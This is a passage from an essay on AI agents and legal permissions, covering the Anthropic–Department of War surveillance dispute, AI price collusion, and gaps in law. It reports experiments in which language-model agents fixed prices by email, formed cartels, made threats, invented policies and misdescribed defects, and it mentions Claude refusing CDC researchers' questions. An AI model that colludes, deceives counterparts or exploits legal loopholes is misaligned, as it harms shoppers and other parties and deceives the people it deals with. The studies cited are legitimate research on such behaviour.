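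Kerr's theory applies to judicial decisions the idea that a permission can depend on friction. If it is right, legal permissions are less fixed in this area than under the energy statute, because courts may withdraw a permission once the effort that limited its use is gone. But courts act slowly. The police used GPS devices for years before *Jones*, and the ruling in *Chatrie* came seven years after the robbery.

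### Why purchases may escape these rulings

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court said that police intruded on a protected interest when they "demand[ed] the information", according to the extracts in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). An agency with a broker's subscription buys information from a willing seller instead of demanding it, and a stranger could buy the same file. In *Carpenter*, the Court also expressly declined to address collection methods involving foreign affairs or national security, a category that covers much of what the Pentagon does.

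One can argue that the difference shouldn't matter. A person whose movements an agency has bought is as exposed as one whose movements it obtained by court order, and her only consent to the sale was tapping "accept" on a weather app. If Kagan's point about ordinary phone use applies when the government demands data, it seems to apply when the government buys it too. Kerr was not persuaded, and concluded in a 2021 essay that the Fourth Amendment generally leaves the government free to buy business records from a willing seller, and that limits on the practice were for legislators to consider. *Chatrie* may have weakened his position, but until a court rules on a purchase, agencies can still treat buying as lawful.

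### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The best record of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put it on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

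These limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the department had it.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that current models were too unreliable for them, while its objection to surveillance was about the law. In the negotiations the company wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the argument in public on 26 February, two days after meeting Secretary of War Pete Hegseth. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that if mass domestic surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up". His example was records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which can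 be bought without a warrant and which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life.

The department's reply was about who decides how it could use Claude. At the meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

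At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In an internal memo dated 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael put the complaint in more legal language, saying that Anthropic had insisted on terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

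### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours, Hegseth and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement in principle for the company's models to replace Claude. The part of the contract that OpenAI published lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law and established oversight protocols. OpenAI said the deal would still prevent mass surveillance of Americans because of existing law, its own technical safeguards and the involvement of its staff.

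Astral Codex Ten's guest writers doubted this. They argued that a contract that allows whatever the law allows cannot close a gap in the law, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its safeguards for outsiders to judge them. They also questioned OpenAI's assurance that the terms referred to the law as it stood at signing, since the general clause contains no date and the department can rewrite many of its own policies. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* reported that the deal did not explicitly rule out using bought data.

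Altman then announced on 2 March that the parties were adding a term prohibiting the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using commercially acquired data. If the signed contract contains that term, the department accepted from one supplier much of what it had refused to accept from another. The word "intentional" would still leave room for dispute, because an agency can collect Americans' records in bulk while looking for someone else.

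### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued twice, because the department had relied on two statutes and each required a different court.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. The statute in that case covers only the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no evidence of that risk. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin did not hold that the department must accept Anthropic's terms, and both sides agreed that the department could buy AI elsewhere.

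On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

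The two courts also viewed the same incidents differently. The appeals court in Washington thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might fail during an operation, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem, and that nobody there seemed dissatisfied. On free speech, the appeals court found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its public statements, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

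Anthropic won under one law and remains excluded under the other. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

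The lawsuits concerned what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its request. Neither court decided whether an agency may use AI to read records it has bought about the whole population.

### Who may add a limit the law lacks

The department's case rests on the legitimacy argument for the entitlement boundary, with the government as the principal. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If each supplier listed lawful acts it would not assist, officers would have to plan around several companies' lists. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates in a system the military depends on. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department telephoned for permission in real time. A commander would have good reason to reject that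 arrangement, and Michael's account, if accurate, is the best evidence for the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto.

However, the argument depends on a public decision that no legislature has made for surveillance. Legislatures have weighed landlords' interests against tenants', but not the government's interest in profiling everyone against the interests of the people profiled. The request also comes from the executive, which limits on surveillance exist to restrain. And because the department writes many of the detailed rules itself, it can partly change what "all lawful uses" permits.

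The test for an old limit gives a clearer answer here than it did for complaints or for learning from books. Judges relied on the limit, as Alito's opinion in *Jones* shows. It mostly kept agencies away from people they had no particular reason to watch, which is close to the sorting that a warrant is supposed to do. It did much less for anyone an agency was determined to watch; the FBI found the staff to wiretap Martin Luther King. The limit protected ordinary people's ability to worship, protest or see a doctor without entering a government file, and the Fourth Amendment gives them at least some claim to that.

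The law would still have set some limits. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that agencies may keep about how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. Scoring each citizen's political loyalty, which Astral Codex Ten gives as an example of a lawful use, might well fail in court. But someone would have to bring the case, and in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Wendel would therefore give an adviser little latitude here. An agent that followed only the entitlement boundary would probably still compile the profiles, because no court has held that buying and reading the records is unlawful.

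Anthropic's right to refuse is easier to defend than the department's language about vetoes suggests. A company can normally decide what it sells and on what terms, and Amodei acknowledged that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the move. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours, so Anthropic's limit did not stop the department from getting AI. For the same reason, it did little to protect the public. It would have worked much better if every leading developer had adopted it, but then a handful of companies would have decided the question for the whole country, without a vote or any way to appeal. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that it was not good for a democracy to leave such decisions to either the Pentagon or a company, however well intentioned. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official,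 answered that the department already had adequate policies on AI and that the dispute had more to do with personalities and politics.

Amodei's two reasons for refusing would also have different consequences if Congress acted. His first reason is that the law has not caught up. This makes a supplier's limit a stopgap, and a statute that expressly allowed agencies to analyse bought data, with whatever safeguards legislators chose, would remove the reason for it. But he also called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and a company that holds this view might go on refusing after such a vote. The first reason fits within the legitimacy argument, because it calls for a public decision that nobody has made. The second is a claim of conscience, which can justify a company in turning down a contract but gives it no authority over what the government does with another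 supplier's model. Alito made the corresponding point about judges in *Jones*, writing that a legislature is well placed to balance privacy against public safety when technology changes quickly.

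## A case to judge: matching competitors' prices without an agreement

Judges could respond to cheap surveillance in *Carpenter* because the Fourth Amendment bans "unreasonable" searches, and they can apply that word to new facts. Competition law gives judges less room. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a court has to find some kind of agreement before it can punish firms for charging the same high price. The EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", which are looser than agreements but still require some contact between the firms.

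Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If the owners agree on a price by phone, they break the law, and in the United States they commit a crime. If each owner instead reads the other's sign every morning and matches the price, they generally break no law, even if they end up charging what they would have agreed on. Economists call this matching tacit collusion when it keeps prices above the competitive level.

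### Why firms may watch and match each other

Matching is often just competition. Competition law is meant to encourage a station to cut its price when a rival does. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 1975 case about sugar producers that firms keep the right to "adapt themselves intelligently" to what competitors do or will probably do. The US Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement. These rulings make matching a strong permission in von Wright's sense.

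Matching prices without an agreement is also hard to remedy, as the legal scholar Donald Turner described in 1962. A judge can order two owners to stop phoning each other, but she can't sensibly order one of them to set his prices as if he had never seen the sign across the road. If she told him what to charge, she would become a price regulator.

Courts also tolerate price matching partly because they believe people find silent coordination hard to sustain. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court doubted that cigarette makers could keep prices high without talking, because they would have to rely on ambiguous signals that rivals might misread. It called the process a "minuet" that is "most difficult to compose and to perform, even for a disciplined oligopoly". The opinion is good evidence that judges noticed this human limit, but weaker evidence that the permission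 depends on it, because the case was about whether a firm that sold below cost could later recover its losses, and the Court treated tacit collusion as lawful in itself.

Some lawyers never accepted that the law should tolerate price matching without an agreement. Richard Posner argued in 1969 that courts could treat some tacit collusion as an agreement. But as a judge in 2015, he ruled for mobile phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages, because the evidence was as consistent with silent coordination as with a conspiracy.

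### How silence can keep a price high

Suppose each petrol station chooses a high or a low price every day. The table gives one station's daily profit.

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Station charges the high price | €1,000 | €200 |
| Station charges the low price | €1,500 | €600 |

On any single day, an owner earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does. If both owners charge it, each earns €600, instead of the €1,000 each would earn if both charged the high price.

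The calculation changes when the owners set prices repeatedly. Say one owner cuts her price on Monday. Her rival notices on Tuesday and cuts his too, they both stay low on Wednesday, and on Thursday they both go back to the high price. She gained €500 on Monday and lost €400 on each of the next two days, so the cut cost her €300. If she expects this response, she won't cut her price.

The faster the rival responds, the shorter the punishment needed to wipe out her gain. If the rival took a week to notice, she would gain €3,500, and it would take nine days of low prices to wipe that out. In this example the punishment must last at least 1.25 times as long as the delay (500 ÷ 400). If software checks competitors' prices every hour, an hour and a quarter is enough.

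Returning to the high price is also hard for people. One owner has to raise her price first, and she earns €200 a day instead of €600 until the other follows. If she isn't sure that her rival will follow, she may prefer to wait. If the rival's software follows within an hour of a ten-hour day, raising her price first costs her at most €40.

Human owners also get tired of checking, mistake a slow week for a rival's secret discount, or lose their temper. Some misjudge which prices are most profitable. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled managers undercut their competitors and overestimated the profit from doing so. Shoppers have therefore benefited from some sellers' lack of skill, and an AI agent can give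 every shop the skill its owner lacks.

### Learning algorithms and German petrol

The best-known early experiment, by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They put two pricing programs in a simulated market with fifteen possible prices. Each program used Q-learning, a method from before the era of language models. It keeps a table of how profitable each choice has been in each situation, usually picks the choice with the best record, occasionally picks one at random, and updates the table. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and each could see only the previous round's prices.

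On a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is a monopolist's profit, the two programs usually ended up between 70% and 90%. With four firms instead of two, the figure fell to about 56%. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back to roughly where they had been. The programs had learned by trial and error to behave like the two petrol stations.

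The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. Critics also pointed out that a competitor could exploit such a program while it was still learning. John Asker and colleagues found that the algorithm's design mattered too, since programs that also calculated what they would have earned at other prices ended up charging much closer to competitive prices.

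Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the effect among German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Their 2020 working paper found that in areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one appeared to adopt the software, but rose by about 28% when both did. The rise took about a year to begin, which would fit software that had to learn. This is a small example of wider use creating a different problem, since the second station's adoption changed what the first one's software could do.

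Higher margins can have other causes. Stations might have bought the software because they expected a good year, or the software might have predicted demand better. The researchers addressed the first possibility by using adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions on one road. Better prediction should also have helped stations with no local competitor, but their margins did not rise. The researchers still had to infer who adopted the software, and the study does not directly show how it worked. Both the study and the Calvano experiment concern technology that is now old.

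### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training that made Q-learning look impractical. Fish and colleagues first released their experiments in January 2024 and revised them in August 2026. They used a market much like Calvano's but had a language model set each firm's prices, with plain-language instructions to maximise long-term profit. After each round, each agent received everyone's prices and its own sales. The instructions did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. No agent was told that its competitor was a machine.

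The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a few words in their instructions. One version included repeated reminders to focus on long-term profit, and the agents earned profits close to a monopolist's. With another version, which included a note that a lower price could sell more units, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

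To find out why, Fish and colleagues examined the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing a price. The instructions that produced higher prices also produced more remarks about avoiding price wars. Because this was only a correlation, they reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another session that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. The price records are also consistent with the agents rewarding and punishing each other, because when one agent set a low price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds, though the response faded over time.

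The results held with random noise, unequal demand, different kinds of pricing agent and a much newer model, GPT-5.2. In two-firm simulations by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann, published in Stanford Computational Antitrust (2026), language models also kept prices above competitive levels without being instructed to.

Firms that use the same model may not need to respond to each other to match prices. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse two sellers who delegate pricing to one pre-trained model with a built-in leaning. For example, if two sellers have independent advisers that each recommend the high price half the time, both sellers are told to charge it 25% of the time. If they share one adviser that gives them both the same answer, both are told to charge it 50% of the time. This happens without any contact between the sellers, who may not know that they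 share a supplier.

### Agents that write to each other

When agents can send messages, many of them agree on prices, which the law already forbids. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied 20 commercial models that each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email each other. Their instructions neither told them to break rules nor forbade it. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), three agents formed a cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a declaration of war.

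Press reports of a New York University study probably refer to the Harvard research. Nair (2026), in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, credits the university's programme on corporate compliance with a May 2026 study in which agents misdescribed defects, invented company policies and coordinated prices. The Harvard work includes all three behaviours, so it would be unwise to count the two studies as separate findings.

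Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, measured how common such messages were in the same simulation. They classified 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. About 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or collusion, and roughly 2.6% of all emails involved collusion. In one collusive email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The researchers did not count agents that matched a rival's price on their own initiative, because they regarded that as ordinary competition.

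Newer models still make such deals but often break them. In a test that the safety company Andon Labs published in summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks below $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14, according to Inc. Russia. Claude Opus 5 sold no water overnight and cut its own price to $2.14 the next day. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six runs and broke eleven agreements.

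Under the entitlement boundary, an agent would refuse to send these emails. It could still watch the rival's price, respond to every cut and wait, as the agents in the Fish experiments did. In the petrol example, each station earns €1,000 a day and customers pay the same price whether the stations agreed on it or reached it without communicating.

### Whether this happens in real shops

Nobody has yet shown that language models raise prices in an actual market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that firms have used them for pricing too recently to generate much public data. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as firms that have started. They also cite a 2026 study that found markups rose faster at firms that adopted AI pricing than at others. But software can raise markups without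 any coordination, by better predicting what each customer will pay.

Real competitors also differ more than two copies of one program do, because they use different models, instructions and information. Li and colleagues report that Keppo and colleagues found collusion weakens under this kind of variety. This seems to conflict with the Fish result that high prices persist with a mixture of pricing agents. Both findings may be right, since the mixtures were different, but the discrepancy means that a result from two similar agents is a poor estimate for a market with ten dissimilar ones.

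The marketplace can also affect prices. *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, from the UW Foster School of Business, describes research that found a platform can recommend products in a way that makes expensive sellers less visible. Pricing algorithms then learn that a higher price loses sales, and prices fall. If the platform shows shoppers more products, expensive ones stay visible and the pressure to cut prices weakens.

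Another problem with the vending tests is that the models knew they were in a simulation. Their readiness to cheat on a cartel is also somewhat reassuring, because a cartel whose members undercut each other by a cent overnight does shoppers little harm. But undercutting is profitable only while rivals respond slowly. In the petrol example, an agent that understood the arithmetic and expected rivals to respond within the hour would not change its price.

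Prices can rise even when firms neither reward nor punish each other. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in 2021 that if one firm can change its prices much faster than another, the slower firm expects its rival to undercut every price cut, so it has less reason to make one. Both firms can end up charging more than the competitive price. Even a well-drafted law against collusive strategies would not cover this.

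### What the new laws restrict

Most of the recent legal activity concerns software that several competitors share. The leading case is about RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the recommendations drew on private lease data from competing landlords. Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least twelve months old. Landlords may still look up advertised rents and match them.

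California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms" in every industry. These are methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing somebody into adopting the price it recommends. Two shops that use the same model fall outside these prohibitions if there was no agreement or coercion. But the law makes it easier to sue, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A shop that matches its rivals' prices without an agreement is therefore more likely to have to defend itself in California, even though the matching is still lawful.

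New York's law, signed in October 2025, comes closer to restricting the permission itself, but only for housing. It prohibits software that gathers rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends what to charge. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such advice also breaks the law. The law makes no exception for public data, and RealPage made this a main complaint in the free-speech lawsuit it filed against the state in November 2025. A landlord can still browse listings herself, but the law could be read to cover an AI agent that browses them for her and suggests a rent.

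European authorities have mostly applied existing rules to shared software. In the *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies using it a message about capping discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies which knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a firm can't escape liability for illegal pricing just because an algorithm chose the price. Neither the ruling nor the guidelines make it unlawful for a firm to respond on its own to public prices.

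Germany went further in 2023, when it gave its competition authority the power to order remedies in a market where competition is persistently failing, even if no firm has broken a rule. Lawful parallel pricing can be a reason to use this power. The authority opened its first such proceeding in 2025, into fuel wholesaling. Austria introduced a blunter rule in 2011, which allowed petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time.

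| Measure | What it restricts | May a firm still match public prices with its own software? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RealPage settlement | One company's use of private data | Yes |
| California's AB 325 | Shared algorithms, where there is an agreement or coercion | Yes |
| New York's rent law | Software that combines several landlords' information | Yes outside housing, doubtful for rents |
| *Eturas* and the EU guidelines | Contact between firms, including through software | Yes |
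| Germany's 2023 power | Persistent failures of competition, whatever the cause | Until the authority orders otherwise |
| Austria's fuel rule | The time at which a station may raise its price | Downwards at any time, upwards only at noon |

Only the German and Austrian measures clearly narrow the permission to match, and neither was written for AI agents. The New York law may do so for rents. American prosecutors have warned companies not to use the technology as an excuse. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in 2026, in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning matters most where there is an agreement to find, because a company whose agent silently matches a competitor's prices does not violate section 1, even if the company understands exactly how the agent does it.

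### Does the permission still make sense?

The argument that lawmakers never meant to allow this is weaker here than it was for bulk surveillance. Courts have considered silent matching many times and allowed it, both because they doubted that firms could easily coordinate this way and because of the problem Turner identified. Agents that coordinate easily would remove the first reason but not the second. A station would still need to know what its competitor charges, and a ban on matching would also stop it from following a price cut.

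Agents reduce that problem. A judge can order a company to change an agent's instructions, whereas she can't order an owner to stop expecting retaliation. A regulator can also test the agent in a simulated market before and after the change. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, argued in 2018 that competition law relies on evidence of communication partly because nobody can inspect a manager's strategy, whereas a pricing program can be inspected. He proposed prohibiting certain kinds of pricing algorithm outright.

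The Fish experiments partly support this. A sentence about selling more at a lower price brought prices down, so an order to change instructions could have an effect. But a regulator would find nothing to prohibit in the instructions that produced near-monopoly profits. They only told the agent, with some repetition, to care about long-term profit, and almost any shopkeeper would write the same.

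## How to treat conduct that no law yet addresses

Courts have considered price matching many times, so an agent that matches prices at least relies on a decision somebody made. Other conduct often falls into a legal gap, where no statute, precedent or settled principle gives an answer. In the energy example, no rule covers the 50,000 households whose agents time their complaints to arrive together so that suppliers pay without checking.

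When the law has a gap, lawyers usually treat whatever it does not forbid as permitted, which is often called the closure rule. The entitlement boundary depends on this rule, because without it an agent would have no instruction for conduct that no law addresses. But it is not obvious what "permitted" means when nobody has considered the conduct.

### Unclear law and silent law

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in his 1979 essay "Legal Reasons, Sources and Gaps", distinguished unclear law from silent law. The law is unclear when a rule uses a vague word or two rules conflict, and silent when no rule applies. Raz held that only unclear law leaves a gap. If a statute lets a customer complain "within a reasonable time" and she complains after eleven months, the wording does not settle the case and a judge has to choose. But if a man claims a right that no law gives him, he doesn't have that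 right, so the judge has to rule for the other side.

On this view, an energy supplier that sued the 50,000 households would lose unless it could cite a rule about timing. This follows from the closure rule, which Raz thought was true simply because of what "permitted" means.

Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, replies that if "permitted" is defined only as "not forbidden", the closure rule amounts to saying that an act nobody has forbidden is an act nobody has forbidden. That is true, but it gives the person who performs the act no protection and the judge no instruction. Judges may well have a duty to dismiss claims that no law supports, but that duty would need its own source, such as a constitution or an established practice of the courts. Navarro also quotes von Wright, who wrote in 1999 that logic cannot guarantee a legal order without gaps.

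The households may not care who is right, since a court would probably dismiss the supplier's claim either way. The question matters more to whoever designs their agents. A dismissal would establish that the supplier had no right to stop the complaints. That is only weak permission, because it would not show that any authority had considered 50,000 coordinated complaints and found them acceptable.

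### Four problems that new technology causes

New technology makes some existing laws unclear and creates conduct that no law addresses. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) examined how law responded to inventions from railways to the internet and sorted the resulting problems into four types, all of which AI agents could cause.

Some new conduct needs rules of its own. Laws for vehicles on fixed track, for example, became necessary only once there were railways. Suppose that 100,000 savers tell their AI agents to watch for signs of trouble at their bank. A rumour appears at noon, and by 12:01 the agents have withdrawn most of the bank's cash. Each saver is entitled to her money, but there may be no rule about how quickly they can all withdraw it, because most savers used to be slow to notice a rumour and even slower to act on it.

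New technology can also make an existing rule uncertain. Before in vitro fertilisation, a child's birth mother was always its genetic mother too. Afterwards, one woman could provide the egg and another give birth, so a rule that gave custody to "the mother" no longer had a clear meaning. AI agents can divide the customer's role in a similar way. Consumer law often requires a seller to tell the customer about an important term before she buys. If her agent reads the term and she doesn't, it is unclear whether the seller has told her.

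Other rules cover too much or too little. For example, a law might ban automated phone calls because they are a nuisance. It would then stop an agent from calling a pharmacy for a deaf person, which bothers nobody, but still let an agent send personalized sales messages to a thousand strangers every night.

Finally, a rule can become obsolete when the facts behind it change. Some American states once wanted cattle to roam freely, so they let a landowner claim for damage by cattle only if he had put up a proper fence. Fencing large areas was expensive, so much of the land stayed open. Then barbed wire made fencing cheap, and the statutes no longer kept the range open. Losing one of Surden's latent constraints can make a rule obsolete in the same way, as with the free complaints procedure in the energy statute.

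Under the closure rule, the bank withdrawals and the nightly sales messages are both simply "permitted", which obscures these differences. The ban on automated calls is fairly good evidence that legislators wanted to protect people from the kind of nuisance the sales messages cause, but no related law provides similar evidence about the bank withdrawals. The case of the customer's agent is different because a law does apply, and the difficulty is how to interpret it.

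Bennett Moses distinguishes inventing something the law does not yet cover, such as the railway, from deliberately changing conduct so that a rule no longer covers it, as a lawyer does when she uses a tax loophole for a client. An agent that switches from calls to messages because the ban mentions only calls is also deliberately avoiding a rule. On Wendel's account, clients are not entitled to results obtained through loopholes, so an agent built on that account should refuse to switch.

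Better drafting can prevent only some of these problems. Bennett Moses imagines a law that requires anti-lock brakes in all cars. To allow other kinds of brake, a legislator could instead require a maximum stopping distance. But this rule would still exclude a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Only a rule like "all must act so as to preserve human life" would be sure to cover every future vehicle, and it would give a car manufacturer almost no guidance. Legislators who can't foresee a technology must therefore choose between rules that will leave gaps and rules too general to follow.

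### Whether silence can be a grant

Wendel argues for respecting legal entitlements because lawmaking settles disagreements. If lawmakers have not addressed some conduct, there is no settlement to respect. An agent that refuses to help with a lawful eviction therefore overrides a public decision, but an agent that refuses to coordinate 50,000 complaints does not, because lawmakers have not yet decided whether to allow such coordination. Wendel wrote about human lawyers, so this conclusion about agents is an inference from his premises, but it seems hard to avoid.

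The absence of a law occasionally reflects a decision. A legislature may debate a ban and vote it down because most members think the conduct should be allowed. That vote is some evidence that the question has been settled, but a bill that stalls, like the one on bought data, is much weaker evidence.

Defenders of liberty can reply more generally that citizens have already settled how to treat all unregulated conduct: they will leave each other alone until the law provides otherwise. Some constitutions make this explicit. Article 5 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man, adopted in 1789 and still in force, provides that nobody may prevent what the law does not forbid. This is the kind of source Navarro thought the closure rule needed, and it makes the rule a real protection rather than just a definition.

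The closure rule, which says that whatever the law does not forbid is permitted, exists mainly to protect people from the state, so a state that relies on it to justify its own intrusions has a much weaker case. In 1979 an English judge, Robert Megarry, held that the police could have the phone of an antiques dealer, James Malone, tapped without statutory authority because nothing made it unlawful, though he added that the subject urgently needed legislation. Malone went to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in 1984 because a state may intrude on private life in this way only if the law indicates with reasonable clarity when it may do so. Parliament passed a statute the following year.

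An AI agent has no liberty of its own to protect, so any liberty at stake belongs to the principal, and perhaps to the developer. A household's freedom to time its complaint is what Hohfeld called a privilege, and it does not entitle the household to anyone's help. A printer may turn down a lawful poster without violating the customer's freedom of speech. Similarly, an agent that declines to coordinate households' complaints leaves each household free to choose when to send its own.

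That answer is a little too simple, because some of this conduct is possible only through agents. No household could coordinate with 49,999 others by hand. People have always used new tools to do things that were impossible before, and a developer who let agents do only what a person could already do would take away much of their value. Most new conduct is also harmless, and nobody should wait for legislators to consider whether two neighbours' agents may negotiate over who mows the shared lawn.

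So an agent that treated every gap in the law as a ban would be nearly useless, and it would restrict its principal when no public decision justified doing so. But a gap doesn't by itself give the agent permission. Whether it should act depends on other reasons, such as the effect on other people. The lawn negotiation affects two households, and both have agreed to it. The coordinated complaints affect suppliers who pay claims they might have contested and customers who wait longer for a decision, and none of them has agreed to this.

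A related argument, fair notice, is that a government should not punish people for something that was lawful when they did it. Many constitutions forbid retrospective criminal laws. If a legislature bans coordinated complaints next year, it should not fine households for coordinating them this year. This is a good reason to protect principals and developers from punishment, but it doesn't require an agent to do the act.

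People also get less warning of liability outside criminal law. When a judge extends negligence or contract law to a new situation, she normally applies the extended rule to the defendant in that case, so the law may turn out to cover conduct that seemed unregulated when it occurred. An agent that treats the law's silence as permission may therefore expose its principal to a claim that neither the principal nor the developer expected.

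### Finding gaps faster than legislatures can close them

An AI system told to seek "maximum profit legally", as Schneier imagines, would treat every gap in the law as permission and look for more gaps. His *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Schneier counts tax advisers as hackers because they search the tax code for flaws much as others search software. He thinks human limits have restrained them, because finding a new hack takes expertise, time, creativity and luck, and the people who do it worry about their reputations and about punishment.

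The cost of finding a gap also limits who can use it. Suppose a scheme saves 1% of a person's income in tax and an adviser charges £20,000 a year to run it. Only people who earn more than £2 million a year would gain. If an agent runs it for £20 a year, anyone who earns more than £2,000 would gain. This is fairer between taxpayers, since gaps have mostly benefited those who could afford to find them. But the tax authority would lose more revenue, and the loss was tolerable only while few people used the scheme.

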